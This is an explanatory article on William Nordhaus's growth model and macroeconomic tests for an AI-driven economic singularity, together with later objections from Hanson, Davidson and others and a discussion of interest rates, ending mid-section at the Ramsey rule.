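# Nordhaus's macroeconomic tests for an approaching economic singularity

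## The question Nordhaus asked in 2015 and the growth model behind it

The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether national economic statistics show any sign that computing and artificial intelligence are about to make growth accelerate without limit. He built a growth model in which this can happen, worked out what it predicts for quantities that statisticians already measure, and compared those predictions with US data. Most of the indicators had not moved in the required direction, and the two that had were moving so slowly that he put the singularity about a century away. He concluded that "the Singularity is not near". Nordhaus (2017) revised the paper under the same title, and the final version, Nordhaus (2021), appeared in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*.

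### Cheap computing and its weight in the economy

The idea of a singularity came from outside economics. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design machines better than itself, which could design better ones still, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers built over the twentieth century. This measure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He extended the trend to predict machines far more intelligent than people, and technological change so fast that it would be "a rupture in the fabric of human history". Nordhaus had a similar series, in which the cost of a standard computation, after inflation,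 fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2012.

Economists, meanwhile, mostly worried that growth would slow. Malthus feared that population would outrun food, and the "Limits to Growth" modellers of the 1970s feared that natural resources would run out. More recently, Robert Gordon argued that the supply of fundamental inventions was declining, and Lawrence Summers warned of a long shortage of demand after the recession that began in 2008. The standard growth models assumed steady growth. Nordhaus wanted a "running scoreboard" to distinguish these futures as new data came in.

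Nordhaus describes the singularity hypothesis as the idea that rapid growth in computation and AI will cross some boundary, after which economic growth will accelerate sharply as improvements cascade through the economy. The computer scientists place this boundary at superintelligence, the point at which people make no difference to economic performance. Nordhaus needed a boundary he could measure, so he dates the singularity to when output grows by more than 20% a year.

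Nordhaus objects that the computing curves don't weight computing by its economic importance. He writes that "the economy does not run on bits alone", since production also needs labour, energy and materials, and consumers need food as well as information. Computers made up about 2% of consumption in 2000, and their price was falling by about 10% a year relative to other goods, so they contributed about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. Even a rapidly improving technology adds little to growth if people spend little on it, so the important question is whether computing's share of spending rises or falls as computing gets cheaper.

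### Substitution, and the ceiling on the demand side

Economists answer that with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace one thing with another as relative prices change. Suppose factory cloth becomes 1% cheaper relative to handwoven cloth, and buyers respond by raising the ratio of factory to handwoven cloth in their purchases by 1.25%. The elasticity is then 1.25, and factory cloth takes a slightly larger share of the cloth budget because its relative quantity has risen by more than its relative price has fallen. If the ratio rises by only 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5 and factory cloth loses share, even though people buy more of it. If the elasticity is exactly one, the shares stay the same.

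In their survey *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) give food as a historical example of low elasticity. People spent much more of their income on food when it was scarce than they do now. Their example of high elasticity is factory goods, which took a growing share of spending from handmade goods as they became plentiful after the Industrial Revolution.

Nordhaus applies the idea first to what consumers buy. The economist William Baumol observed that productivity hardly rises in some activities, such as live performance, so their costs climb relative to everything else. If people keep buying them anyway, the stagnant sectors take up a growing share of total spending and pull average growth down, an effect known as Baumol's "cost disease". Nordhaus uses "cost euphoria" for the reverse, in which spending shifts towards the fast-improving sectors.

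Nordhaus's example has two products, information and handicrafts, made from the same inputs. Productivity rises by 10% a year in information and not at all in handicrafts. The ratio of information's share of spending to handicrafts' share then grows at (σ − 1) times the difference between the two productivity growth rates, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. With σ = 1.25, that is 2.5% a year. An information share of 2% becomes 2.6% after a decade, which Nordhaus says is almost exactly what happened to the share of computers. The shift adds 0.06 percentage points to the yearly growth of consumption.

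If the elasticity stays above one, information eventually accounts for nearly all spending and consumption growth approaches 10%. It cannot go higher, because it is an average of the sectors' growth rates and 10% is the highest of them. In 2015 Nordhaus still wrote of a "demand-side Singularity", but by 2017 he had dropped the phrase and said outright that unbounded growth can come only from the supply side. The demand-side effect could still be large. On Trammell and Korinek's reading, a rise in the elasticity from below one to one or more could add the whole rate of improvement in computing to consumption growth. At the speed of Moore's Law, that would be a dramatic change, though not an explosion.

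### The supply-side model

In production, the rapidly improving good is an input, and the economy can use its output to make more of that input. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of computer science and a leading economist, had come close to this point in 1965. He believed that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, yet he expected a rise in productivity that was "not greatly accelerated". Nordhaus doubts that both can be true. Simon also argued that capital's share of national income would stay roughly constant, so labour would receive almost all the gains from higher productivity. Nordhaus thinks Simon was wrong about the constant share, and in Nordhaus's own model capital's share can rise.

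Growth theory already contained one route to explosive growth. In models where research produces knowledge, growth rises without limit if there are increasing returns to research, so that doubling the inputs more than doubles the flow of new knowledge. Nordhaus set this route aside because productivity growth had not been accelerating and he found it unattractive to assume away diminishing returns to research. In his own model, the pace of invention is set outside the model, and any acceleration in growth comes from substituting information for labour.

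Output Y comes from capital K and labour L, and a technology term A multiplies the work that each unit of capital does:

Y = F(AK, L)

The product AK is "effective capital": twice as many machines, or machines twice as good, count the same. Progress of this kind is capital-augmenting. Nordhaus treats information capital (computers, communications equipment, software and similar assets) as the only capital there is and sweeps every other input into labour, which grows at a constant rate n. People save a constant fraction s of output and turn it into new capital, while a fraction δ of the existing stock wears out each year:

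dK/dt = sY − δK

Dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital, sY/K − δ. Output growth is then a weighted sum of the growth of the two inputs. The weight on effective capital, α, is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital rises by 1%. In a competitive economy, where each input earns what it adds at the margin, α also equals capital's share of national income. Writing g( ) for a growth rate, and putting the pieces together:

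g(Y) = α[g(A) + sY/K − δ] + (1 − α)n

What happens next depends on how α moves as effective capital piles up, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour decides that.

With an **elasticity of one**, the share α never changes. Capital and output end up growing at the same rate, g(Y) = n + [α/(1 − α)]g(A). With a capital share of one third and technology improving at 10% a year, output would grow at a steady 5% a year plus the growth of the labour force, which is fast by historical standards.

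If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one, labour becomes the bottleneck. Capital's share falls towards zero, and so does the first term of the equation. Growth therefore falls to n, and output per person stops rising however quickly computers improve.

**Elasticity above one.** Capital's share rises towards one and the labour term disappears. Output becomes proportional to effective capital, Y = cAK for some constant c, so output per unit of capital, Y/K, equals cA and rises as fast as technology does. If technology improves at a constant rate h, then from some late date T onwards

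g(Y) = h + s(Y/K at date T)e^(h(t − T)) − δ

The middle term grows exponentially, and so the growth rate itself has no upper bound.

Growth accelerates in this model even though innovation never speeds up, a feature the economist Robin Hanson also remarked on in *Failed Singularity Model*. Part of the acceleration comes from capital's rising share, α. A 10% improvement in capital adds 3.5% to output when α is 35% and nearly 10% when α is close to one. This effect is limited, as it is on the demand side, but saving adds a further effect that has no limit. Suppose α is already close to one, the economy saves a fifth of its output, and a year's output equals half the capital stock. Saving then adds 10% to the stock in a year, before wear. If technology improves at 10% a year, output per unit of capital doubles about every seven years, so the same saving rate adds 20% to the stock after seven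 years and 40% after fourteen. With an elasticity of one or less, diminishing returns to capital prevent this, because each addition to the stock lowers what the next one yields.

Both ingredients are necessary. Trammell and Korinek show that with an elasticity above one but no further progress in A, capital accumulation can drive growth by itself, at a constant rate. If A also keeps improving, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. They call this a "Type I growth explosion", as distinct from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a definite time. Nordhaus's singularity is Type I, and so is Kurzweil's by his own account, since he wrote that growth rates would be extraordinarily large but finite. Neither type could continue for ever in a physical universe, so Trammell and Korinek treat them as descriptions of what growth might resemble for a while,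 until land, energy or something else runs short.

### The simulation

Nordhaus found the result surprising, so he ran a simulation to check that it was not a mistake and would not take millennia to appear. He held labour constant, let capital-augmenting technology improve by 10% a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. In the simulation, little changes for decades. Growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share passes 80%. After about 70 years, growth is too high to fit on his chart and capital's share is approaching 100%. The timing of this acceleration depends heavily on the inputs. Nordhaus added in 2017 that slower growth of capital greatly delays it, but the outcome is the same as long as effective capital grows faster than labour.

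Wage growth also climbs, reaching 200% a year in year 80. The labour share still heads for zero because output grows even faster than wages. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a rewritten version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek (2023) give a wage formula for a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. With labour fixed and no progress in labour's own productivity, wages grow at 1/σ times the rate of output, or four fifths of it when σ = 1.25. Workers therefore grow rich very fast while falling steadily behind the owners of capital. Wages would stand still only if capital and labour were perfect substitutes.

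The analysis so far treats all labour as identical. Nordhaus also considers an economy in which machines replace unskilled workers perfectly and skilled workers only imperfectly. The unskilled wage then falls with the price of capital, while the skilled wage rises rapidly. He compares these unskilled workers to the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who could add several columns of figures at once and were in great demand until calculating machines arrived. Machines could instead replace skilled workers such as doctors and professors first.

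Nordhaus's statement that the rate of return on capital falls to zero as growth accelerates does not fit his model. In his equations, once output is proportional to AK, another unit of capital yields cA, which rises with technology. Trammell and Korinek accordingly describe the interest rate as rising too.

### One year worked by hand

The simulation's chart covers decades, and the yearly changes are small. When the elasticity σ is constant, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share is proportional to effective capital per worker raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ, so it grows at (σ − 1)/σ times the growth rate of effective capital per worker.

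For example, if σ is 1.25, then (σ − 1)/σ is 0.2. If technology improves by 10% in a year and the number of machines per worker rises by 3%, effective capital per worker grows by about 13%. The example assumes that capital initially receives 35% of income and labour 65%, and it treats all capital as information capital, which favours the singularity hypothesis. The ratio of capital's share to labour's then grows by 0.2 × 13% = 2.6%, from 0.538 to 0.552, which raises capital's share by about 0.6 percentage points, to 35.6%. In the first year, better technology adds 35% of 10%, or 3.5%, to output, and the extra machines add about another 1%. In the second year, another 10% improvement in technology adds 3.56%.

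A change of that size would go unnoticed in a single year's accounts. For capital's share to rise from 35% to 80%, the level at which Nordhaus's simulated economy takes off, effective capital per worker has to multiply about 22,600 times. At a steady 13% a year, that takes a little over eighty years, or less if accumulation speeds up. If the elasticity were 0.8 and everything else stayed the same, capital's share would fall by about three quarters of a percentage point in the first year, and technology would add a little less to output every year after that.

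## The tests and their results, from the 2015 paper to the 2021 article

Nordhaus looked for these small yearly changes in several decades of data. In the 2015 paper, he ran seven tests on US data, one on what consumers buy and six on how the economy produces. Five were negative, and the two positive ones were for capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital. In January 2017, he replaced two of the production tests with new ones.

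### Consumer spending

On the demand side, Nordhaus tested whether spending shifts towards the goods whose prices fall fastest. He regressed the change in each category's share of spending on the change in its relative price, using official figures for 89 categories of consumption going back to 1929. A positive coefficient means that categories lose share as they get cheaper, so demand is inelastic. The coefficient was 0.44 for 1929–2012 and 0.19 when he pooled the shorter periods. If the elasticity of substitution is constant, the coefficient equals one minus the elasticity, so these results imply elasticities of about 0.56 and 0.81. For the latest period, 1990–2013, the coefficient was −0.17, which implies an elasticity of about 1.17, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a value of one.

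He also looked separately at six information-technology categories. Their combined share of spending rose in every period, but individually they showed no consistent pattern. Between 1990 and 2012, the relative price of information equipment fell by 21.1% a year and its share of spending grew by 4.7% a year. Video equipment also became cheaper, by 11.1% a year, but its share of spending fell.

To estimate the effect on growth, Nordhaus used 12 industries that had reliable price data and made up about a third of the economy in 2012. Shifts in spending among them lowered consumption growth by 0.098 percentage points a year, in line with his round figure of −0.1%. Most of this came from gasoline, which people keep buying when its price jumps. Without gasoline, the loss was 0.015 points. The effect is negative either way, but this smaller effect is closer to zero than to Baumol's cost disease.

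### Four negative tests on the production side

The most direct prediction is that productivity growth should rise. In 2015 Nordhaus used the Bureau of Labor Statistics series for total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. In private business it grew by an average of 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, and the growth rate trended slightly downward. In 2017 Nordhaus extended the record back to 1890 using Robert Gordon's historical estimates. Growth by decade climbed from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and had fallen to 1.0% a year in 2000–14.

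Nordhaus calls this test "decidedly negative", but he doesn't think it can single out information technology, because productivity growth could speed up for other reasons. A negative result rules out a takeoff that is already well under way, but it could miss one in its early stages, because growth in his simulation barely changes for decades.

Two further tests count only in the 2015 paper. As information capital spreads through the economy, the price of capital goods should fall faster and faster relative to wages. Nordhaus found that for all private fixed assets (buildings, equipment and intellectual property) it fell by 1.4% a year in 1960–90, 1.5% in 1990–2000 and only 0.5% in 2000–12. Wages should also grow faster, provided the elasticity of substitution is not too high. Real pay per hour, including fringe benefits, grew by 1.8% a year across the economy in 1960–90, 2.0% in 1990–2000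 and 1.1% in 2000–13. In private business the figures were 2.3%, 2.6% and 1.5%. All three rates rose slightly in the 1990s, during the first internet boom, and then fell below their 1960–90 levels.

The last of the negative tests concerns the capital-output ratio. Nordhaus expected it to rise at an accelerating rate because information capital improves quickly and makes up a growing part of the stock, although other economists dispute the direction. He used government statistics on private capital, corrected for quality. The ratio fell by 0.5% a year in 1960–90, 1.2% in 1990–2000 and 0.2% in 2000–12. Information capital grew faster than output, but by a shrinking margin. The stock of computers outpaced output by 21.1% a year in the 1990s and 6.3% after 2000, and the stock of software by 10.2% and then 3.2%. These assets were too small a part of total capital to raise the overall ratio.

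### The two positive tests and the hundred years

If a singularity is approaching, capital's share of national income should rise towards 100%. Nordhaus counted all income other than pay as capital income and fitted trends to the data from 1948 onwards, both for the whole economy and for non-farm business. In both, the share had risen by about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990. Since 2000 it had risen faster, by 0.47 points a year in the whole economy and 0.42 in non-farm business.

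Nordhaus regards these figures as an upper bound. "Capital income" here includes depreciation, mineral royalties, the earnings of the self-employed and some pay, and other economists had attributed much of the increase to housing or measurement error. He also had no good explanation for the rise, so he could not say whether information technology contributed to it.

Nordhaus extended the trend in a straight line to 80%, the level at which his simulated economy takes off. At 0.47 points a year, the US share would reach that level in about 2100, give or take 20 years depending on which years the regression includes. This implies a starting share of about 40%, since 85 years at that rate adds 40 points. In his summary table, he rounds the wait up to "100 years", again give or take 20.

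Projecting capital's share along a straight line makes little difference over this range, even though the process is supposed to accelerate. An increase of 0.47 points on a share of 40% raises the ratio of capital's share to labour's by about 2%. If that ratio keeps growing at 2% a year, as it would in the model, the share reaches 80% after roughly ninety years, or sooner if capital accumulation speeds up. The choice of trend matters much more. At 0.19 points a year, the whole-economy figure since 1990, the rise from 40% to 80% would take about 210 years, far outside Nordhaus's margin of 20 years. The 80% threshold also comes from a single simulation.

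The other positive test is information capital's share of the total capital stock, which should also approach 100%. Nordhaus gives these shares of private fixed assets at current cost:

| Type of capital | 1960 | 1990 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information processing equipment | 1.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| of which computers | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Intellectual property | 2.8% | 4.6% | 6.4% |
| of which software | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
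| of which research and development | 1.5% | 2.8% | 3.6% |

Equipment and intellectual property together rose from 4.6% of the capital stock in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012. Nordhaus projected information capital's share forward at its 1960–2012 growth rate and found that it would not reach 80% within a century. With the combined figures, the share grows about 1.5% a year and would take nearly 140 years to reach 80%. But most of the increase had happened by 1990, when the combined share was already 9.1%. At the 1990–2012 growth rate, reaching 80% would take more than four centuries. Nordhaus also took the 80% threshold from the previous test, where it refers to capital's share of income, not the make-up of the capital stock, so this second date is even rougher than the first.

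The two results don't support each other very well. If information capital were driving the rise in capital's share of income, one would also expect it to be taking over the capital stock. Instead, the share of computers and related equipment fell after 1990, which surprised Nordhaus. Software's share more than doubled, but from a very low base, and much of research and development has little to do with computing.

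### The elasticity of substitution, added in 2017

In the 2017 revision, Nordhaus dropped the price and wage tests without giving a reason and left their data in an appendix. The first new test checks whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one, as a singularity requires.

Earlier studies disagreed about the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Kenneth Arrow and colleagues mostly found values below one in 1961, and Ernst Berndt got about 1.2 in 1976. Robert Chirinko favoured a value below one in his 2008 survey. In 2014 Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated about 1.25, the value Nordhaus used in his simulation, while Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval found 0.7 for US manufacturing.

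Nordhaus made his own estimates from data on US non-farm business for 1948–2014. He compared the ratio of capital's income share to labour's with the amount of capital per unit of labour. If the two rise together, capital seems to be replacing labour easily, and the elasticity comes out above one. But technology that favours one input over the other can also shift the shares, and the results depend on how he allows for this:

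| Period | No steady bias in technology | Steady bias in technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–2014 | 1.08 | 0.66 |
| 1948–65 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| 1965–2014 | 1.19 | 0.83 |

Correcting for errors that persist from one year to the next raises all of these estimates slightly, to a maximum of 1.27, and makes them less certain. With the correction, most are statistically indistinguishable from one. Nordhaus scored the test as ambiguous.

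The right-hand column deserves more attention than Nordhaus gives it. His own growth model has a steady bias towards capital, and every estimate that allows for such a bias is below one. The left-hand column could still be correct, because official capital figures already count some improvements in quality as additional capital. But the evidence for an elasticity above one depends entirely on the assumption that technology has no further bias.

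Nordhaus also calculated how easily information capital replaces other capital (the elasticity of substitution), using changes in its relative price and its share of the capital stock. For information processing equipment, the elasticity was 1.57 over 1929–2015, but it fell from 1.70 in 1965–89 to 1.03 in 1989–2000 and 0.71 in 2000–15. For software, it stayed above one, at 1.25 in the latest period. The long-run average for hardware supports the singularity hypothesis more than the recent figures do.

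### Whether the statistics miss the acceleration

Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, argued in 2015 that an explosion of productivity was under way in Silicon Valley and that official statistics missed it. Statisticians calculate real output by removing price changes from spending, so if they overlook an improvement in quality, they overstate inflation and understate growth. Nordhaus answered Varian at length in 2015 and made mismeasurement a separate test in 2017.

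Part of Nordhaus's answer in 2015 was that errors in price indexes hardly affect some of the tests. Capital's share of income and information capital's share of the capital stock are both ratios of money values, so these errors mostly cancel out. Productivity growth and real wages are much more exposed. The two tests least affected are also the two positive ones, and the hundred-year estimate is based on them, so that date might be no closer even if Varian is right about productivity.

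Nordhaus then separated business purchases from consumer purchases. In 2002 Americans bought $1,217 billion of domestic information technology goods and services, about 11% of GDP, and businesses accounted for 77% of this. Errors in measuring business purchases don't cause the national total to understate growth. If an airline uses underpriced internet services to run its fleet more efficiently, the gain appears in the airline's productivity.

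That leaves the consumers' 23%, or about 2.5% of GDP. Nordhaus supposed that statisticians understate productivity growth for these products by 10% a year, "surely an upper bound", and concluded that they understate total productivity growth by 0.025% a year. This figure, which appears in both drafts, is ten times too small, because 10% of 2.5% is 0.25%. He used the same method correctly for mobile phones in 2017, when he calculated that a bias of 2 percentage points a year on 2.3% of consumer spending adds about 0.05 points to growth.

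The correction weakens Nordhaus's claim that the error "hardly makes a dent" in the productivity slowdown. Adding a quarter of a point a year would raise productivity growth in 2000–14 from 1.0% to about 1.25%, close to the 1.3% average for 1949–2014. Statisticians also missed improvements in earlier decades, so the true gap may not have narrowed by that much. The conclusion about the singularity doesn't change, because a constant error, even at the upper bound of 0.25 points, adds the same amount to growth every year, whereas the singularity requires growth that keeps rising.

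Free online services raise a separate problem, because national accounts value them at their price, which is zero. In 2015 Nordhaus estimated their worth from the time people spend on them. He assumed that 245 million adults spend 1.5 hours a day online, a third of it for personal purposes, and that each personal hour is worth $9 more than an hour of what they would otherwise be doing. He calculated a total of about $135 billion, or 0.7% of GDP, which would have added 0.04 points a year to growth since 1995. His assumptions give about $400 billion, or roughly 0.1 points a year, which is still small. Nordhaus left the calculation out in 2017. He also cited Gordon's argument that older inventions such as indoor plumbing, anaesthetics and electricity brought far larger benefits that the accounts never recorded.

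In 2017 Nordhaus added a test that looks for signs of mismeasurement in other industries. If statisticians badly underestimate how fast computers and software are improving, they will also underestimate the inputs of every industry that uses them. Those industries will then seem to produce more and more output that their measured inputs don't explain, so total factor productivity growth should speed up outside information technology. He checked this with detailed industry figures for 1987–2014, concentrating on industries whose output is easy to measure.

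Only computers and electronics stood out, with productivity growth of 7.6% a year, and even that growth slowed from 11.0% before 2000 to 4.5% afterwards. Of the 34 lines in Nordhaus's table, 14 show faster growth after 2000 and 20 show slower. Productivity growth rose from 2.1% to 3.2% a year in air transport and fell from 2.1% to 0.6% in rail.

Nordhaus saw no obvious pattern in the table, but one cluster of gains is in the information sector, which went from −0.4% a year to 2.3%. Publishing (including software), broadcasting and telecommunications, film and sound recording, and data processing all sped up. These industries largely produce information technology or deliver their products through it, so their gains are weak evidence of effects on the rest of the economy. Elsewhere the gains are scattered, and Nordhaus scored the test as negative. The test covers only what businesses buy,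 so it can't detect benefits that go directly to consumers.

### The published article

The six indicators in the 2021 article, as listed in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, match the tests in the 2017 revision one for one. They don't include the demand-side test, which Nordhaus had stopped counting in 2017.

| Test | 2015 paper | 2017 revision | Among the six in 2021? |
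|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending shares | Negative | Negative, but not counted | No |
| Productivity growth | Negative | Negative | Yes |
| Capital share | Positive, 100 ± 20 years | Positive, 100 ± 20 years | Yes |
| Capital-goods prices relative to wages | Negative | Dropped | No |
| Capital-output ratio | Negative | Negative | Yes |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Positive, over 100 years | Positive, over 100 years | Yes |
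| Real wages | Negative | Dropped | No |
| Elasticity of substitution | Not a test | Ambiguous | Yes |
| Mismeasured productivity | Discussed, not a test | Negative | Yes |

Nordhaus calls his conclusion "tentative" in the article's opening pages, as he had in 2015, and adds that the tests "can give early warning signs". The blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reprints those pages. Some of the data were old by the time the article came out. In the spreadsheets that Nordhaus (2021) deposited as *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the capital stock file dates from June 2014, so the published results for the capital-output ratio and for information capital probably stop no later than 2013. He last changed the two productivity files in August and September 2019.

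## Objections from forecasters and economists

The economists and forecasters who responded to Nordhaus mostly accepted his figures but disagreed about how far into the future they apply. Parts of his model also raise doubts about which way some indicators should move if a singularity is approaching.

In *Failed Singularity Model*, Robin Hanson wrote that Nordhaus's paper "sets a good standard for future efforts", and he asked whether anyone could find a simple, concrete model of a singularity that fits the data better. By his count, the data contradicted four of the six production-side predictions. He added that the best estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below one, which prevents a singularity in Nordhaus's model. But he called that model far from the only possible one, so its failure doesn't rule out the others.

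Users of the Effective Altruism Forum discussed the final article when it came out in 2021. One commenter accepted weak productivity growth and slow trends in capital as evidence against a singularity soon. From such economic arguments alone, the commenter put the chance of one by 2100 at probably less than 50%, but kept "a meaningful probability soon". Another user asked whether this meant rejecting David Roodman's growth model, which was fitted to thousands of years of world output and gave much earlier dates. The commenter agreed with a third user, Max Daniel, that Nordhaus's method was not inherently more trustworthy than Roodman's, since it used a small amount of short-term data and made stronger assumptions about technological change. But the commenter still thought Roodman's dates were too early by at least 20 to 40 years, because slow growth tends to persist once it sets in.

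### The longer record of growth

Roodman worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation interested in the risks of AI. His colleague Tom Davidson (2021) assessed the chance that world output will grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100, in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* The long record makes such growth seem less strange. In Roodman's data, growth in world output first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. His model extends this pattern and gives a median date of 2043 for the first year of growth above 30%, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065.

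Davidson doubts those dates. He thinks growth accelerated in the past because more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This feedback ended around 1880, when people in rich countries began having fewer children as they grew richer. Roodman's model leaves out this change and so predicts faster growth since 1960 than the world has had. But if AI systems could replace workers, an economy could again turn extra output into extra labor, and Davidson thinks growth would then probably start to accelerate.

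Nordhaus's data go back no further than 1890. If Davidson is right, they all come from the period when the loop was broken, and steady growth in that period is poor evidence about what would happen if AI restored the loop. Davidson admits that the long record relies on very uncertain estimates of ancient output. He therefore gives more weight to the recent data when forecasting the near future and to the long record when forecasting later dates.

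Davidson applies the same rule to Nordhaus's tests. He considers the absence of warning signs in the macroeconomic data a reason to doubt explosive growth "within the next couple of decades", but weak evidence about later growth, so he and Nordhaus hardly disagree about the period up to about 2040. He also suggests that the rapid growth of machine learning might itself be an early sign. He puts the chance of explosive growth this century above 10%, multiplying a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one in three that it then causes explosive growth.

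### A jump in substitutability

The main objection to the tests is that the economy's parameters may change. In a forum thread about Nordhaus's paper, one commenter argued that the singularity begins only once machine intelligence crosses a threshold, and so is "almost by definition invisible in present data".

In the 2017 draft, Nordhaus points out that labour productivity doubles when an aeroplane needs one pilot instead of two, but becomes infinite when it needs none. While machines can do only part of a job, a firm still needs people for the rest, and adding more machines soon stops helping. Once machines can do the whole job, the firm can replace its workers for the price of the machines. An elasticity of substitution estimated before that point may therefore be a poor guide to the elasticity afterwards. Nordhaus himself says there is no reason for it to be constant over time. Davidson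 finds that in many growth models, explosive growth depends crucially on this elasticity rising above one.

The usual reply is that adoption takes time. Companies must buy computers and reorganise their work before they can replace many people, so investment and income shares should move before growth does. One early reader of Nordhaus's paper noted that businesses took years or decades to learn to use steam and electricity. Nordhaus answered that machines that replace intelligence differ from machines that multiply human work, but he too expected "warning signals" that would give people time to prepare.

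His model gives some idea of how much time. Nordhaus's date is distant because capital's share of income starts out rising slowly, and a higher elasticity would change that. If effective capital per worker grows by 13% a year, as in the worked example earlier, the results are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Change in capital's share in the first year | Years from 40% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.7 points | Never |
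| 1.25 | +0.6 points | 73 |
| 2 | +1.5 points | 29 |
| 5 | +2.4 points | 18 |
| Perfect substitutes | +3.0 points | 15 |

Capital's share would probably give an earlier warning than growth. A sudden jump from 0.8 to 5 would turn a falling capital share into one rising five times as fast as the trend Nordhaus found. Over five years the share would rise from 40% to 52%, while growth in output per worker would rise only from 5.2% to 6.8%. Growth figures are also noisy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) fitted a simple statistical model to US quarterly growth since late 2020. A single quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10% would fall well outside the range the model predicts, but a quarter at 5% would not.

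This supports the reply, with two reservations. The share starts to move only after the elasticity has changed, so data up to 2014 can't rule out a jump in 2030. The times in the table also depend on the 13% figure. If AI sped up technological progress too, so that effective capital per worker doubled every year, an elasticity of 5 would take capital's share from 40% to 80% in a little over three years. An exercise updated as slowly as the 2021 article, with capital stock data probably about eight years old, could miss the whole transition.

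The jump in growth might come late or never. Davidson discusses a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which a single essential task that nobody can automate is enough to hold back growth, however well machines do everything else. In the model, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only for a while, and faster growth lasts only if automation continues. Nordhaus cites related work by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which innovation keeps creating new tasks that people do better than machines, but he thinks truly superintelligent machines would eventually automate tasks faster than new ones appeared. Davidson puts the chance that some bottleneck prevents 30% growth at less than one half, though he says he has spent very little time on the question.

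### Whether the early phase has already begun

Capital's share was already rising by 0.47 points a year, close to the 0.6 points the model gives with an elasticity of 1.25. Could the US economy have been in the early, quiet phase of a singularity without Nordhaus recognising it?

The productivity figures make this unlikely. With a capital share of 40%, technology that improves capital by 10% a year adds 4% a year to output from the start, but measured total factor productivity grew by 1.0% a year in 2000–14. That figure excludes some improvements in machines, which statisticians count as extra capital, but wages would still reflect them. In the model, wages would grow by about 4% a year, but real pay per hour across the US economy grew by 1.1% a year in 2000–13.

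The comparison is a little unfair, because the model treats all capital as information capital. If information capital instead earns a tenth of all capital income, its improvement adds only 0.4% a year to output, which is compatible with the productivity figures. But that improvement raises capital's share by only about 0.05 percentage points a year, a tenth of the measured rise. With an elasticity of 1.25, the model can match either figure but not both, so something other than better computers, such as housing or measurement error, probably explains most of the rise in capital's share.

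In his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation, Kurzweil accepts that measured productivity growth has slowed since the 1990s but argues that GDP leaves out most of the value of information products. The roughly $3.1 million that MIT spent on a computer in 1963 all counted as economic activity, while a smartphone hundreds of thousands of times more powerful counts for only a few hundred dollars. Kurzweil also puts a value on the time people spend on social media and estimates a benefit to American users of more than $1 trillion a year.

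That is much more than Nordhaus's estimate for the whole internet and equals about 5% of US GDP in 2019. If it built up over 15 years, it added roughly 0.3 points a year to growth. This would account for a good part of the productivity slowdown, but it falls far short of the missing 3 points, and a steady addition would not make growth accelerate.

### The direction of the capital-output ratio

Nordhaus expected the capital-output ratio to rise at an accelerating rate. But his equation for the late stage of a singularity, Y = cAK, seems to imply that K/Y falls as technology improves.

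The contradiction disappears because Nordhaus's prediction is about capital in efficiency units, AK, rather than raw capital, K. In the worked example, which starts with a capital share of 35%, the number of machines per worker grows by 3% a year, effective capital per worker by 13% and output per worker by about 4.5%. Even in the first year, the ratio of raw capital to output falls by about 1.5% and the ratio of effective capital to output rises by about 8.5%. The acceleration is more doubtful, because the effective ratio, AK/Y, must eventually level off at the constant 1/c as capital's share approaches 100%.

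The test depends on how fully the statistics adjust capital for quality. Nordhaus used quality-corrected figures, which suit his prediction, and they still showed a falling ratio. If the corrections were incomplete, the measured ratio would lie between the raw and the effective one. In the worked example, it would still rise if statisticians measured more than about 15% of the improvement in machines. A falling ratio is therefore fair evidence against a singularity on the scale of the worked example. It is much weaker evidence against one in which information capital is still a small part of the total, because the rest of the stock could mask its growth.

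### Interest rates

Bond prices depend on what investors expect, so they could in principle reflect a jump in substitutability before it happens. But economists disagree about which way interest rates would move.

Nordhaus states that the return on capital falls to zero, which conflicts with his own equations, and he says the same of real interest rates (interest after inflation). He took the idea from John Maynard Keynes, who imagined capital becoming so plentiful that its owners could earn almost nothing from it. Nordhaus himself explains that Keynes's scenario needs an elasticity below one, whereas a singularity needs one above it.

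Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that interest rates would rise. They describe Nordhaus as having tested one specific set of assumptions among many, and they want an indicator that holds across a wide range of models. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. Economists often write this as the Ramsey rule:

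r = ρ + γg

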